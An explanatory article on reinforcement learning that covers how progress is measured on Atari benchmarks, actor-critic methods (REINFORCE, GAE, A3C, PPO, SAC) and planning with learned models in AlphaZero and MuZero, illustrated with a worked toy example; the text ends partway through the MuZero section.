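# How learning algorithms and world models contribute to progress in reinforcement learning agents

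## What does a reinforcement learning agent learn, and what counts as progress?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to earn higher rewards in future. Unlike an image classifier trained on labeled photographs, the agent is not told the correct move. Agents trained this way have beaten a world champion at Go and play most Atari games better than people do, and laboratories use the same approach to train language models. It is less clear whether this progress came from small refinements to standard algorithms, unconventional methods that replace a central part of them, or growth in computing power, data and training environments. The answer depends on what an agent learns and which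 kind of improvement one measures.

### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a *reward*, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent picks actions using its *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in the current state.

In the Atari game Breakout, the actions are joystick moves, the reward is the change in the score, and the state is roughly the picture on the screen. In the standard theory, the state and the action together must contain everything needed to predict what comes next, but a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, therefore gave their agent four consecutive frames at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)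 warns that the assumption can fail when the state is poorly designed or information is hidden.

An agent that always grabbed the largest immediate reward would play most games badly. What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

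The short form on the right means that the return from this step is this step's reward plus the discounted return from the next one, so an estimate for a later state can help correct the estimate for an earlier one.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting future rewards by a factor γ. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends, and it favours finishing tasks quickly. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

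The *value function*, V(s), gives the average return an agent can expect when starting from state s. It is always defined for a particular policy, since a better policy can earn a higher return from the same state.

An example is a toy environment with two states, S and M, and two actions, "take" and "wait". Each episode, or run from start to finish, begins in S.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
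|---|---|---|---|
| S | take | 1 | the episode ends |
| S | wait | 0 | state M |
| M | take | 3 | the episode ends |
| M | wait | 0 | the episode ends |

With a discount of 0.9 and a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability in each state, the values can be calculated directly. In M, the agent gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so V(M) = 1.5. In S, it gets 1 half the time. The other half, it gets no immediate reward but moves to M, which has a discounted value of 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. So V(S) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.175.

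In S, waiting (1.35) is better than taking (1), even though waiting itself gives no reward and the policy in M is only a coin toss. The best policy waits in S and then takes in M, for a return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the discount γ were below one third, the agent would do better to take the 1 and leave.

### With a model or without one

The four-row table is a complete *model* of this environment because it gives the reward and what follows for every state and action. An agent that had the table could use *planning*, which means comparing courses of action in advance, to work out the 2.7 without playing any episodes. Real environments rarely come with a table, so the agent has to learn an approximation, called a *world model*, from experience. *Model-based* agents use such a model to plan or to generate extra experience.

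*Model-free* agents do neither. They act, observe the rewards, and adjust their policy or value estimates accordingly. This is easy in the toy environment, but even there the coin-tossing agent gets the reward of 3 in only one episode out of four. In a game where success takes hundreds of correct moves in a row, random play may never succeed.

Murphy classifies popular model-free methods by what they learn. Q-learning learns a value for each state-action pair, REINFORCE learns only a policy, and actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value function that helps train it. These components can be combined, and a model-based agent often has a policy and a value function in addition to its model.

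The usual argument for a model is that it reduces how much experience the agent needs, which matters when each step involves a real robot or a real patient. But Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, point out that learning and using a model takes computing time and memory, and that errors in the model limit what the agent can gain from imagined experience.

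Methods also differ in whose actions the agent can learn from. An *on-policy* method needs data from the agent's current policy, while an *off-policy* method can learn from any player's actions, including those of the agent's earlier versions or of a human. If the coin-tossing agent logs a hundred episodes, their average return from S will be near 1.175, which is right for the coin-tosser but badly wrong for an improved agent that waits in S and takes in M. An on-policy method therefore needs fresh episodes once the policy has changed much. But the log entry "waited in S, got 0, arrived in M" stays true whoever chose to wait, so Q-learning can repeatedly combine it with its latest estimate of the best action in M.

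Off-policy agents therefore store old steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. DQN, the 2015 agent that first reached human level on many Atari games, made one update for every four steps of play. BBF, the agent introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) reviewed published results on Atari and simulated robots and found that almost all the reductions in the experience needed came from off-policy algorithms.

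### Atari as a measuring stick

Much of the evidence comes from old console games, so the benchmarks need a short introduction. *Atari 57* is a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600 that researchers use to test general competence, on the reasoning that outsiders designed the games and did not tailor them to any algorithm. *Atari 100k* keeps 26 games and allows the agent 100,000 steps in each, or 400,000 frames, which is a little under two hours of play. The *human-normalised score* puts every game on one scale, where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional human tester. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a recent world-model agent, gives the usual formula:

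$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference values for human-normalized scores. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human scores 14.6, so an agent that ties its opponent, scoring 0, gets a normalized score of 20.7 / 35.3, or about 0.59. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human scores 30.5, so an agent that scores 300 gets a normalized score of about 10.4.

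A game of Pong stops at 21 points, so perfect play gives a normalized score of only 1.18, while a strong run at Breakout counts for nearly nine times as much. A few games like Breakout can dominate the mean. Researchers therefore also report the median or the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs.

The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. BBF is model-free, while its main rival on Atari 100k, EfficientZero, plans with a learned model. *Mixture-of-World-Models* (2026) reports a higher mean for BBF (224.7% against 194.5%) but a higher median for EfficientZero (109.0% against 91.7%).

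On these benchmarks, "superhuman" means better than a human tester who had about two hours of practice per game. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that this baseline may understate what people can do.

### Four kinds of progress

The most obvious measure is the final score, which is how well the agent plays at the end of training, however much training it needed. Agents can be ranked by their average score across games or by how many games they play well, and the rankings can differ. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model, reached a mean of 5,662% of the human score on Atari 57, while Agent57, a model-free agent from the same company, reached 4,766%. But MuZero beat the human baseline on only 51 of the games and did no better than random play in Venture. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the baseline on all 57, which is arguably the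 bigger achievement for someone who wants an agent that does not fail completely at an unfamiliar task.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained Agent57 for 78 billion frames, about 41 years of continuous play, before it passed the human score at Skiing. The second measure of progress is *sample efficiency*, or how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given score. Dorner defines it as one divided by the number of samples needed. The definition fixes the score and counts the samples because needing twice as many samples means half the efficiency, whereas nobody can say whether twice the score is twice as good. Atari 100k instead fixes the number of samples and compares scores.

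*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human on this measure in both mean and median after two hours of play. Its median was 1.16, though it outscored the human in only 14 of the 26 games. DQN had trained on 500 times as much data.

However, an agent that learns faster at first may not end up playing better. Schwarzer and colleagues trained two older agents, SPR and its successor SR-SPR, for a million steps, ten times the usual number. SR-SPR was stronger at 100,000 steps, but its advantage had faded by the end.

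The third measure is *compute efficiency*, or how little computation a method needs to reach a given score. It often conflicts with the second, because the simplest way to learn more from each step is to train on it more often. For example, researchers retuned Rainbow, a model-free successor to DQN, for small amounts of data and made it more than ten times as sample-efficient, but Dorner also cites a 32-fold increase in computation per sample. If both figures apply to the same run, the agent needed about a tenth of the play but three times the total computation. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a robot, but not for a simulator that can produce frames with little effort.

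More recently, Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five copies of BBF side by side and averaged their value estimates. The interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose from 0.84 to 0.96, while computation rose about eightfold. I would not call this the obvious way to use more computation, because they ran everything at two updates per step, and Schwarzer and colleagues had already raised plain BBF's score above 1.0 with eight, only four times as many. More computation does not guarantee a gain. When Feigenbaum's team instead widened BBF's network to about the same total size as the five copies, computation rose 14-fold and the score fell to 0.72.

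Wall-clock training time is a bad proxy for any of this. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours because it ran on tens of specialised chips. EfficientZero trains in 8.5 hours and BBF in 10, but EfficientZero uses four graphics processors and about 512 processor cores, while BBF uses half a graphics processor and a single core.

The last measure is generality, meaning whether one algorithm works across many tasks with the same settings. In the game Skiing, the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the run, so an agent has to look far ahead. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found that R2D2, an earlier model-free agent, could beat the human score in Skiing with a discount of 0.9999, but the same discount made it unstable across the full range of games. Reporting only the Skiing result would leave out the fact that the agent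 needs an expert to adjust it for every new game.

Retuning also takes extra experience to find good settings. Dorner points out that published sample counts usually leave this out and cover only the final run. An agent that works without retuning avoids most of this extra experience. The best-known attempt at such an agent is DreamerV3, the world-model agent from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which uses the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

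Agents trained on a single game can still outscore general-purpose models at that game, though they can do nothing else. *AtariBench* (2026) compared such agents with general-purpose vision-language models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 30-second stretches of play. The specialized agents scored highest in 14 of 16 games.

### Incremental or unconventional?

An *incremental improvement* changes one part of a standard method but keeps its overall structure. An *unconventional method* replaces a central part, for instance by having a computer search for the learning rule that researchers normally write by hand. Neither label indicates how much the change helps. BBF is highly incremental. Schwarzer and colleagues built it from SR-SPR by enlarging the network, resetting the weights more aggressively during training and adjusting a few schedules, using mostly components that were already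 public. These changes doubled SR-SPR's score with nearly the same amount of computation.

Progress is harder to label when world models are involved. In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues wrote that there was "virtually no work" on model-based learning of video games from images, and they quoted a survey from the year before to the effect that nobody had clearly shown planning with a learned model to succeed on Atari. Their agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the next frames of a game and trained its policy inside that simulation. This was unconventional at the time, and in most games SimPLe beat the best model-free agents on the same small budget. Other researchers then retuned Rainbow, a model-free agent, and it matched SimPLe, with each ahead in 13 of the 26 games. Changing an existing agent's settings had improved performance about as much as building a new kind of agent.

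By 2026, world models were no longer unusual. Six of the seven agents that *Mixture-of-World-Models* compares on Atari 100k learn one. The exception, BBF, is trained partly to predict its own internal representation of future states, and Schwarzer and colleagues describe EfficientZero's equivalent as "extremely similar". BBF is model-free under the usual definition because it does not plan with these predictions or generate experience from them, but a slightly different definition would make it model-based.

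Describing an agent as an incremental improvement or a new kind of agent requires a date and a baseline for comparison. EfficientZero is a variant of MuZero and an incremental improvement on it, but it is a different kind of agent from the model-free ones that dominated Atari in 2019. Both descriptions are accurate, and a tally of where progress came from will look different depending on which one it uses.

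## How does an actor-critic agent learn from its actions?

An agent needs a way to turn rewards into a better policy, whether or not it has a world model. Most strong agents use an *actor-critic* method, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. The reasons for having a critic are clearest if we first consider how an agent learns without one.

### Learning from returns alone

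The policy is usually a neural network whose behaviour depends on adjustable weights, written θ. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced REINFORCE, a family of rules for changing such weights by trial and error. The agent plays an episode and then, for each action it took, shifts the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

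Here η is a small step size, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction of change that increases the chosen action's probability fastest. The return G scales the step, so an action followed by a high return gains more probability than one followed by a low return.

Williams showed that these steps follow the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate rewards and in some with delayed ones. The general result is the *policy gradient theorem* of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning With Function Approximation*. Without discounting, it reads

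$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t Q(s_t,a_t)\, g_t\right]$$

where J is the policy's average return, g_t is the gradient ∇ log π from the REINFORCE rule, and the *action value* Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The formula contains no derivative of the environment, so an agent can estimate it from play alone, without knowing how its actions change the state. Sutton and colleagues also showed that a learned approximation can help estimate Q, and they proved that one version of this procedure converges to a locally optimal policy.

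REINFORCE uses the observed return in place of Q, which is right on average but noisy in any single episode. In the toy environment with states S and M, suppose the probability of waiting in S is a logistic function of one number, x. When that probability is one half, ∇ log π is +0.5 for waiting and −0.5 for taking. With a step size of 1, an episode of "take" returns 1 and changes x by −0.5, while "wait, take" returns 2.7 and changes x by +1.35. "Wait, wait" returns 0 and leaves x unchanged, so the agent learns nothing from that failure.

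The average move, weighted by how often each episode occurs, is +0.0875, so the agent slowly learns to wait. But half of all episodes move x in the wrong direction. The agent would have to average about 75 episodes before the typical error shrank to the size of the gradient. The problem gets worse in longer tasks, because the return after an action also depends on everything the agent does later.

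### Subtracting a baseline

Part of the noise comes from the fact that REINFORCE treats a return of 1 as good news, even in a state where the agent usually gets more. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* b(s), a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because π ∇ log π equals ∇π and the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1:

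$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The usual baseline is the value function. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In S, waiting has an advantage of 1.35 − 1.175 = +0.175 and taking has −0.175. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that weighting each action by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. But the agent does not know the true advantage and has to estimate it.

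The simplest estimate is the return minus the baseline. For the episode "wait, wait", this gives 0 − 1.175 = −1.175 for the first wait and 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 for the second. The agent now learns from its failure, but it makes both waits less likely, even the first, which was the right move. Updates from the other two kinds of episode, "take" and "wait, take", have to correct the error on the first wait.

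### The one-step temporal-difference error

A critic can separate the two moves. The return satisfies G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1}, and once the agent has reached the next state, the critic already has an estimate of what G_{t+1} will be on average. Putting that estimate in its place and subtracting the baseline gives the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

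For "wait, wait", the first wait now has a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 1.5 − 1.175 = +0.175. The second has a TD error of 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, since the episode ends there. The first error is the same whatever the agent does after reaching M. If the critic is correct, the TD error equals the advantage on average.

The table compares the three methods by how far each episode moves x, the number that sets the chance of waiting in S.

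| Episode | Probability | REINFORCE | Return minus baseline | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1/2 | −0.5 | +0.0875 | +0.0875 |
| wait, take | 1/4 | +1.35 | +0.7625 | +0.0875 |
| wait, wait | 1/4 | 0 | −0.5875 | +0.0875 |
| average | | +0.0875 | +0.0875 | +0.0875 |

All three have the same average. The baseline cuts the number of episodes needed from about 75 to about 30, and the TD error cuts it to one. The reduction in noise is general, but one episode is enough only with an exact critic, two equally likely actions and an environment without randomness.

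The critic learns from the same number. After each step, it moves V(s_t) a fraction of the way towards r_t + γV(s_{t+1}). Learning from a target that includes the critic's own estimate is called *bootstrapping*, and it can be slow. Suppose V(S) and V(M) both start at zero and the agent plays "wait, take". The reward of 3 raises V(M), but V(S) stays at zero because V(M) was still zero when the agent left S. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) point out that it therefore takes many updates for a reward to affect the values of the earlier states that led to it.

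Authors disagree over whether a value function used only as a baseline counts as a critic. Mnih and colleagues also call that arrangement actor-critic. Sutton and Barto, in a textbook passage quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, reserve the term for methods that bootstrap, arguing that only bootstrapping makes the result depend on how good the value estimates are.

### Between one step and the whole episode

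The TD error trusts the critic after one step, while the full return never trusts it. An *n-step return* lies in between, using n real rewards and then the critic's estimate:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

A larger n reduces *bias*, or systematic error from an inaccurate critic, because the factor γⁿ shrinks the critic's contribution. It also increases *variance*, or random scatter, because the sum depends on more of the agent's later choices.

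Instead of picking one n, the *λ-return* averages all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\left(G_t^{(1)} + \lambda G_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2 G_t^{(3)} + \cdots\right)$$

Subtracting V(s_t) turns this into an estimate of the advantage, and the formula then becomes much simpler. Each n-step return minus V(s_t) equals the sum of the first n discounted TD errors, since the intermediate values cancel. The TD error l steps ahead appears in every n-step return with n greater than l, and the weights of those returns add up to λˡ. The result is *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE:

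$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The generalized advantage estimate equals the one-step TD error at λ = 0 and the full return minus the baseline at λ = 1. The formula had appeared in earlier work, but Schulman and colleagues analysed it and applied it to large neural networks.

Suppose the critic's estimate of V(S) is correct at 1.175, but its estimate of V(M) is still 0. The one-step estimate for waiting in S is then −1.175, which is lower than the −0.175 for taking, so the agent learns to take. More episodes do not help while the estimate of V(M) stays wrong. With λ = 0.95, the estimates for waiting average −1.175 + 0.855 × 1.5 = +0.11, which is below the true value of +0.175 but correctly positive.

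In the 2015 experiments, Schulman and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot with ten motorised joints to run. Each training run used the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time. They got the best results with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, and found that the bias at λ = 0 was too large for good performance. In a separate task, where the same robot had to stand up from lying on its back, a value function always helped, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 gave roughly the same results.

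### From a pole on a cart to A3C

The two-part design is much older than deep learning. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) built a system that learned to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One adaptive element chose which way to push the cart. The other, the critic, learned to predict failure, so it could evaluate the first element's choices at every moment instead of only at the end.

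Later work replaced parts of this design but kept the actor and critic separate. The policy gradient theorem gave the actor's update a firmer mathematical basis. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed algorithms in which a linear critic learns from TD errors and the actor follows an approximate gradient, with the two learning at different rates.

Mnih and colleagues brought the actor-critic design to deep networks in 2016 with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic). Successive frames of a game resemble one another, which makes it hard to train a network on them in order. DQN dealt with this by training on old steps drawn at random from a replay buffer, which only works with off-policy methods. A3C instead runs 16 copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. At any moment the copies are in different situations, so their combined data are varied enough for an on-policy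 method. The actor and the critic share all layers of one network except the last, and A3C estimates the advantage from n-step returns. The agent also gets a small bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of its policy, to keep it from settling on a poor policy too early.

After four days of training on 16 processor cores, the best version of A3C reached a mean of 623% of the human score on 57 Atari games. The strongest earlier agent in the comparison, a variant of DQN, reached 464% after eight days on a graphics processor, but its median score was higher, at 128% against A3C's 113%. A3C improved training time more than sample efficiency, because it uses each step once and then discards it. Mnih and colleagues suggested that adding a replay buffer could greatly reduce the data it needs.

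### PPO: several updates from one batch

Training on each batch of experience several times before discarding it would make better use of the data. But the policy gradient is valid only for the policy that collected the data, and repeated updates on the same batch often change the policy so much that performance collapses. An earlier method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), prevents this by limiting how much each update can change the policy, but it is mathematically complicated and hard to use when the actor and critic share a network.

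Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a simpler device. Their method, PPO, compares the new policy with the one that collected the data through the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

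where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

The first "wait" in S has an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.175. As training raises the probability, the ratio and the objective rise too. Once the probability reaches 0.6, the ratio is 1.2 and the objective stays constant beyond that point, so this sample stops pushing the probability up. For the second "wait", with an advantage of −1.5, the objective stops rising once the probability has fallen to 0.4.

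The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose that updates on other samples have raised the probability of the second "wait" to 0.7, a ratio of 1.4. The unclipped term is 1.4 × −1.5 = −2.1 and the clipped one is −1.8. If the objective used only the clipped term, it would be flat here and its gradient would not correct the mistake. The minimum is −2.1, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. Clipping removes the incentive for the policy to move too far but does not prevent it from doing so. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to TRPO's limit that avoids the heavier computation.

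A full round of PPO goes as follows:

1. Several copies of the agent play a fixed number of steps with the current policy.
2. The critic's estimates and GAE give an advantage for every step.
3. The algorithm makes several passes over the batch in small random portions. It improves the clipped objective and reduces the critic's squared error, often with an entropy bonus as in A3C.
4. The agent discards the batch and starts again with the new policy.

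Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO scored 0.76 with ε at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. A version that penalised large policy changes instead of clipping them scored 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, which was negative because of a very poor result on one task. Some limit on policy changes was clearly necessary, but the choice between clipping and a penalty made much less difference.

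Across 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer, but ACER more often had the best score at the end of training. Averaged over the whole of training, PPO scored best in 30 games, ACER in 18, and A2C, a synchronised version of A3C, in one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER scored best in 28 games and PPO in 19.

PPO keeps A3C's parallel actors, critic and entropy bonus, adds GAE and changes the objective. Schulman and colleagues say it differs from a plain policy gradient program by a few lines of code. PPO is an incremental improvement in that it keeps the overall structure, as did most of the steps that led to it from the 1983 pole-balancer.

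### Soft actor-critic: learning from old experience

PPO still needs fresh data for every round, which is hard to collect on a physical robot. *Soft actor-critic*, or SAC, is off-policy, so it can reuse earlier experience stored in a replay buffer. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the version in common use.

SAC's critic learns action values Q(s, a) instead of state values. For a stored step from s to s′, its target is

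$$r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right)$$

where the *current* policy picks a′. It therefore does not matter which older policy chose the stored action. The last term rewards entropy, and the temperature α sets how much that counts against ordinary reward. In state M, taking is worth 3 and waiting 0, so with α = 1 the ideal policy takes about 95% of the time. As α approaches zero, it always takes. The actor then learns by following the slope of Q towards better actions, which suits continuous choices such as the angle of a robot's leg.

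An actor trained to choose actions with high Q values will also choose actions whose Q values are too high by mistake. SAC therefore trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It computes its targets with slowly changing copies of both critics to keep the targets stable. The first version, introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) earlier that year, worked well only if someone chose a suitable α for each task. The later version adjusts α automatically.

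In tests by Haarnoja and colleagues, SAC learned considerably faster than PPO on the harder simulated robots. DDPG, an older off-policy actor-critic method, made no progress on three of them. A real four-legged robot also learned to walk using SAC in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without any simulation. It had practised only on flat ground but could also handle a slope and walk down stairs.

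### What a critic costs

The most obvious drawback of a critic is that it has to be trained too. In A3C this adds little work, because the critic is just an extra output on a network it shares with the actor. SAC has two critics and a slowly changing copy of each, which makes four networks besides the actor. Some methods for training language models leave the critic out.

An inaccurate critic can also bias the actor's updates. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues argued that bias is more harmful than variance, because more data reduces variance, but a biased algorithm can settle on a poor policy however much data it has. They also updated the actor before the critic, because if the critic had first fitted the latest batch perfectly, every TD error would be zero and the actor would have nothing to learn from.

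The most serious problem is instability, which Murphy says can arise when learning combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and *function approximation*, meaning that a formula or network estimates the values instead of a table with a separate entry for each state. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two states and a single weight w. The critic estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the next as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct w is 0.

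Suppose the agent trains only on steps out of the first state. The target for that state is γ × 2w, so each update changes w in proportion to (2γ − 1)w. If γ is above one half, each update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8% per update and reaches about 2,200 times its starting value after a hundred updates. This happens because raising the first estimate also raises the second, which raises the target again. On-policy data would include enough steps out of the second state to pull w back to zero. A table would store the two estimates separately, and full returns would give the critic the correct target of zero, since the reward is always zero. The failure doesn't require a neural network, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses about a similar example from 1995.

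DQN and SAC combine all three ingredients and usually work anyway. To find out how close such agents come to failure, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 different settings on 57 Atari games. In their set-up, no true value could exceed 100, so any higher estimate was unrealistic. The estimates never grew without limit, but they often passed a million before coming back down, and agents with unrealistic estimates tended to play worse.

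With plain Q-learning, the agent's value estimates went above 100 in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in 21% when it bootstrapped after ten. Computing targets with a slowly changing copy of the network and correcting for overestimated values also helped, and SAC uses versions of both. Under plain Q-learning, estimates went above 100 more often with large networks (67% of runs) than with small ones (53%), but the best-playing agents had large networks.

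## How does an agent plan with a learned model before it acts?

PPO and SAC choose each action by sampling from the policy, which takes one pass through a network. An agent with a model can try several courses of action inside the model and compare the results before it acts in the real environment. This is called *decision-time planning*. The agent can also learn from the comparison, because it usually produces a better policy than the one the agent started with.

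### AlphaZero, which knows the rules

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its model is perfect because the programmers supplied the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero uses a single neural network as both its policy and its value function. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

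No computer can examine every possible sequence of moves in chess. AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible futures one position at a time, mostly along promising lines. Each *simulation* starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates a running average for every move on the path with the result. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero counts how often the search chose each move from the current position. Those counts, scaled to add up to 1, are the improved policy π, and AlphaZero picks its move from them.

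At the end of the game, training reduces the loss

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate v towards the actual result z. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's probabilities π. The next search then starts from a better network and produces better targets still.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search helps because it averages evaluations over many positions, so the neural network's occasional large errors tend to cancel out, whereas the search in traditional chess programs passes the largest error up to the root of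 the search tree.

The four hours are a misleading measure of efficiency because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at the time. A full training run in chess used 44 million games. AlphaZero is also less general than its results in three games might suggest. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that the same algorithm learns all three, but that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

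### MuZero's three functions

Atari games and robots do not come with a rulebook that a search can consult. MuZero, the successor that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaces the rules with a learned model. It has three parts, all neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (\hat r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (\hat p^k, \hat v^k) = f(s^k)$$

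The *representation function* h turns what the agent has observed into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers. In Atari, it takes the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction function* f outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The superscript k is the number of imagined steps, so s³ is the hidden state after three imagined actions.

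AlphaZero used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero checks legality only for moves from the real current position. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves, but the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so the network has to learn that nothing further happens there.

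### How the search picks what to try

At each point in the tree, the search follows the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the average return from simulations that took this action, P is the policy's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has taken it. The second term is a bonus for actions to which the policy gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. An action's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. MuZero's c grows slowly with the number of simulations, but stays between 1.25 and 1.29 for 800 or fewer.

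In the toy environment from earlier, taking in S gives 1 and waiting leads to M, where taking gives 3. Suppose the policy still gives each action a probability of 0.5, the critic's value for M is 1.5, and the search has tried each action in S once. Taking then has an average value of 1, and waiting has 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. Both have a bonus of 0.44, so the next simulation waits and reaches M.

Say it tries "take" there. The reward of 3 is worth 2.7 from S, and the average for waiting rises to about 2.03. The bonus for taking in S has grown to 0.54 and the one for waiting has fallen to 0.36, but waiting is still well ahead, at 2.39 against 1.54. As the simulations continue and the search settles on "take" in M, the average for waiting approaches 2.7. (MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, which I have left out here.)

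The search uses the critic to evaluate states at the edge of the tree. It found that waiting was promising without playing to the end of the episode, because V(M) estimated the total reward from M onward. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and each simulation calls the dynamics function only once.

### Training over imagined steps

To train the model, MuZero picks a stretch of stored play and feeds the first observation to h. It then applies g five times, using the actions the agent really took, and compares the predictions at each step with what happened:

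$$\ell_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat p^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, \hat v^k) + \ell^r(r_{t+k-1}, \hat r^k)\right]$$

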